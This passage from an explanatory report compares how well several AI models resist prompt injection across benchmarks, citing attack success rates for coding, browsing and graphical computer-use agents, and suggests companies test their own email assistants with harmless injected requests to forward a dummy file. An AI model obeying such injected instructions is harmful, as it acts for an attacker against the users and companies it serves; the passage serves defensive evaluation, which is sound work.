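Sonnet 5 did worst on the Gray Swan benchmark and best on coding and browsing. Mythos 5 was a close second to Opus 5 on the benchmark but let through eight times as many browser attacks. Opus 4.8 was at or near the bottom on every test, so some large differences are consistent across the tests.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders on two robustness tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most robust and Luna the least. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks. TechRepublic gives average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Some of the reversal may arise because one test counts single attempts and the other counts any success in 15. But a buyer looking for the most robust model would choose Sol based on the first test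 and Luna based on the second.

Results disagree partly because the agents tested do different kinds of work. According to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but succeeded 78.6% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards, and 57.1% of the time with them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku largely matched Anthropic's best models in adaptive tests of coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks on graphical computer use.

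Until someone has compared test rankings with attacks on deployed systems, a buyer should give most weight to tests that closely resemble the planned deployment. The buyer can also run such a test itself. Before launch and at intervals afterwards, a company could send its own email assistant harmless injections that ask it to forward a dummy file to a test address. This measures $q_j$ for the actual model, settings, tools and safeguards, including any changes the supplier has made without notice. To estimate $n_j$, the company would have to keep the outside messages its assistant reads and search them for real attempts, and the count would still miss any that neither the software nor the staff recognised.
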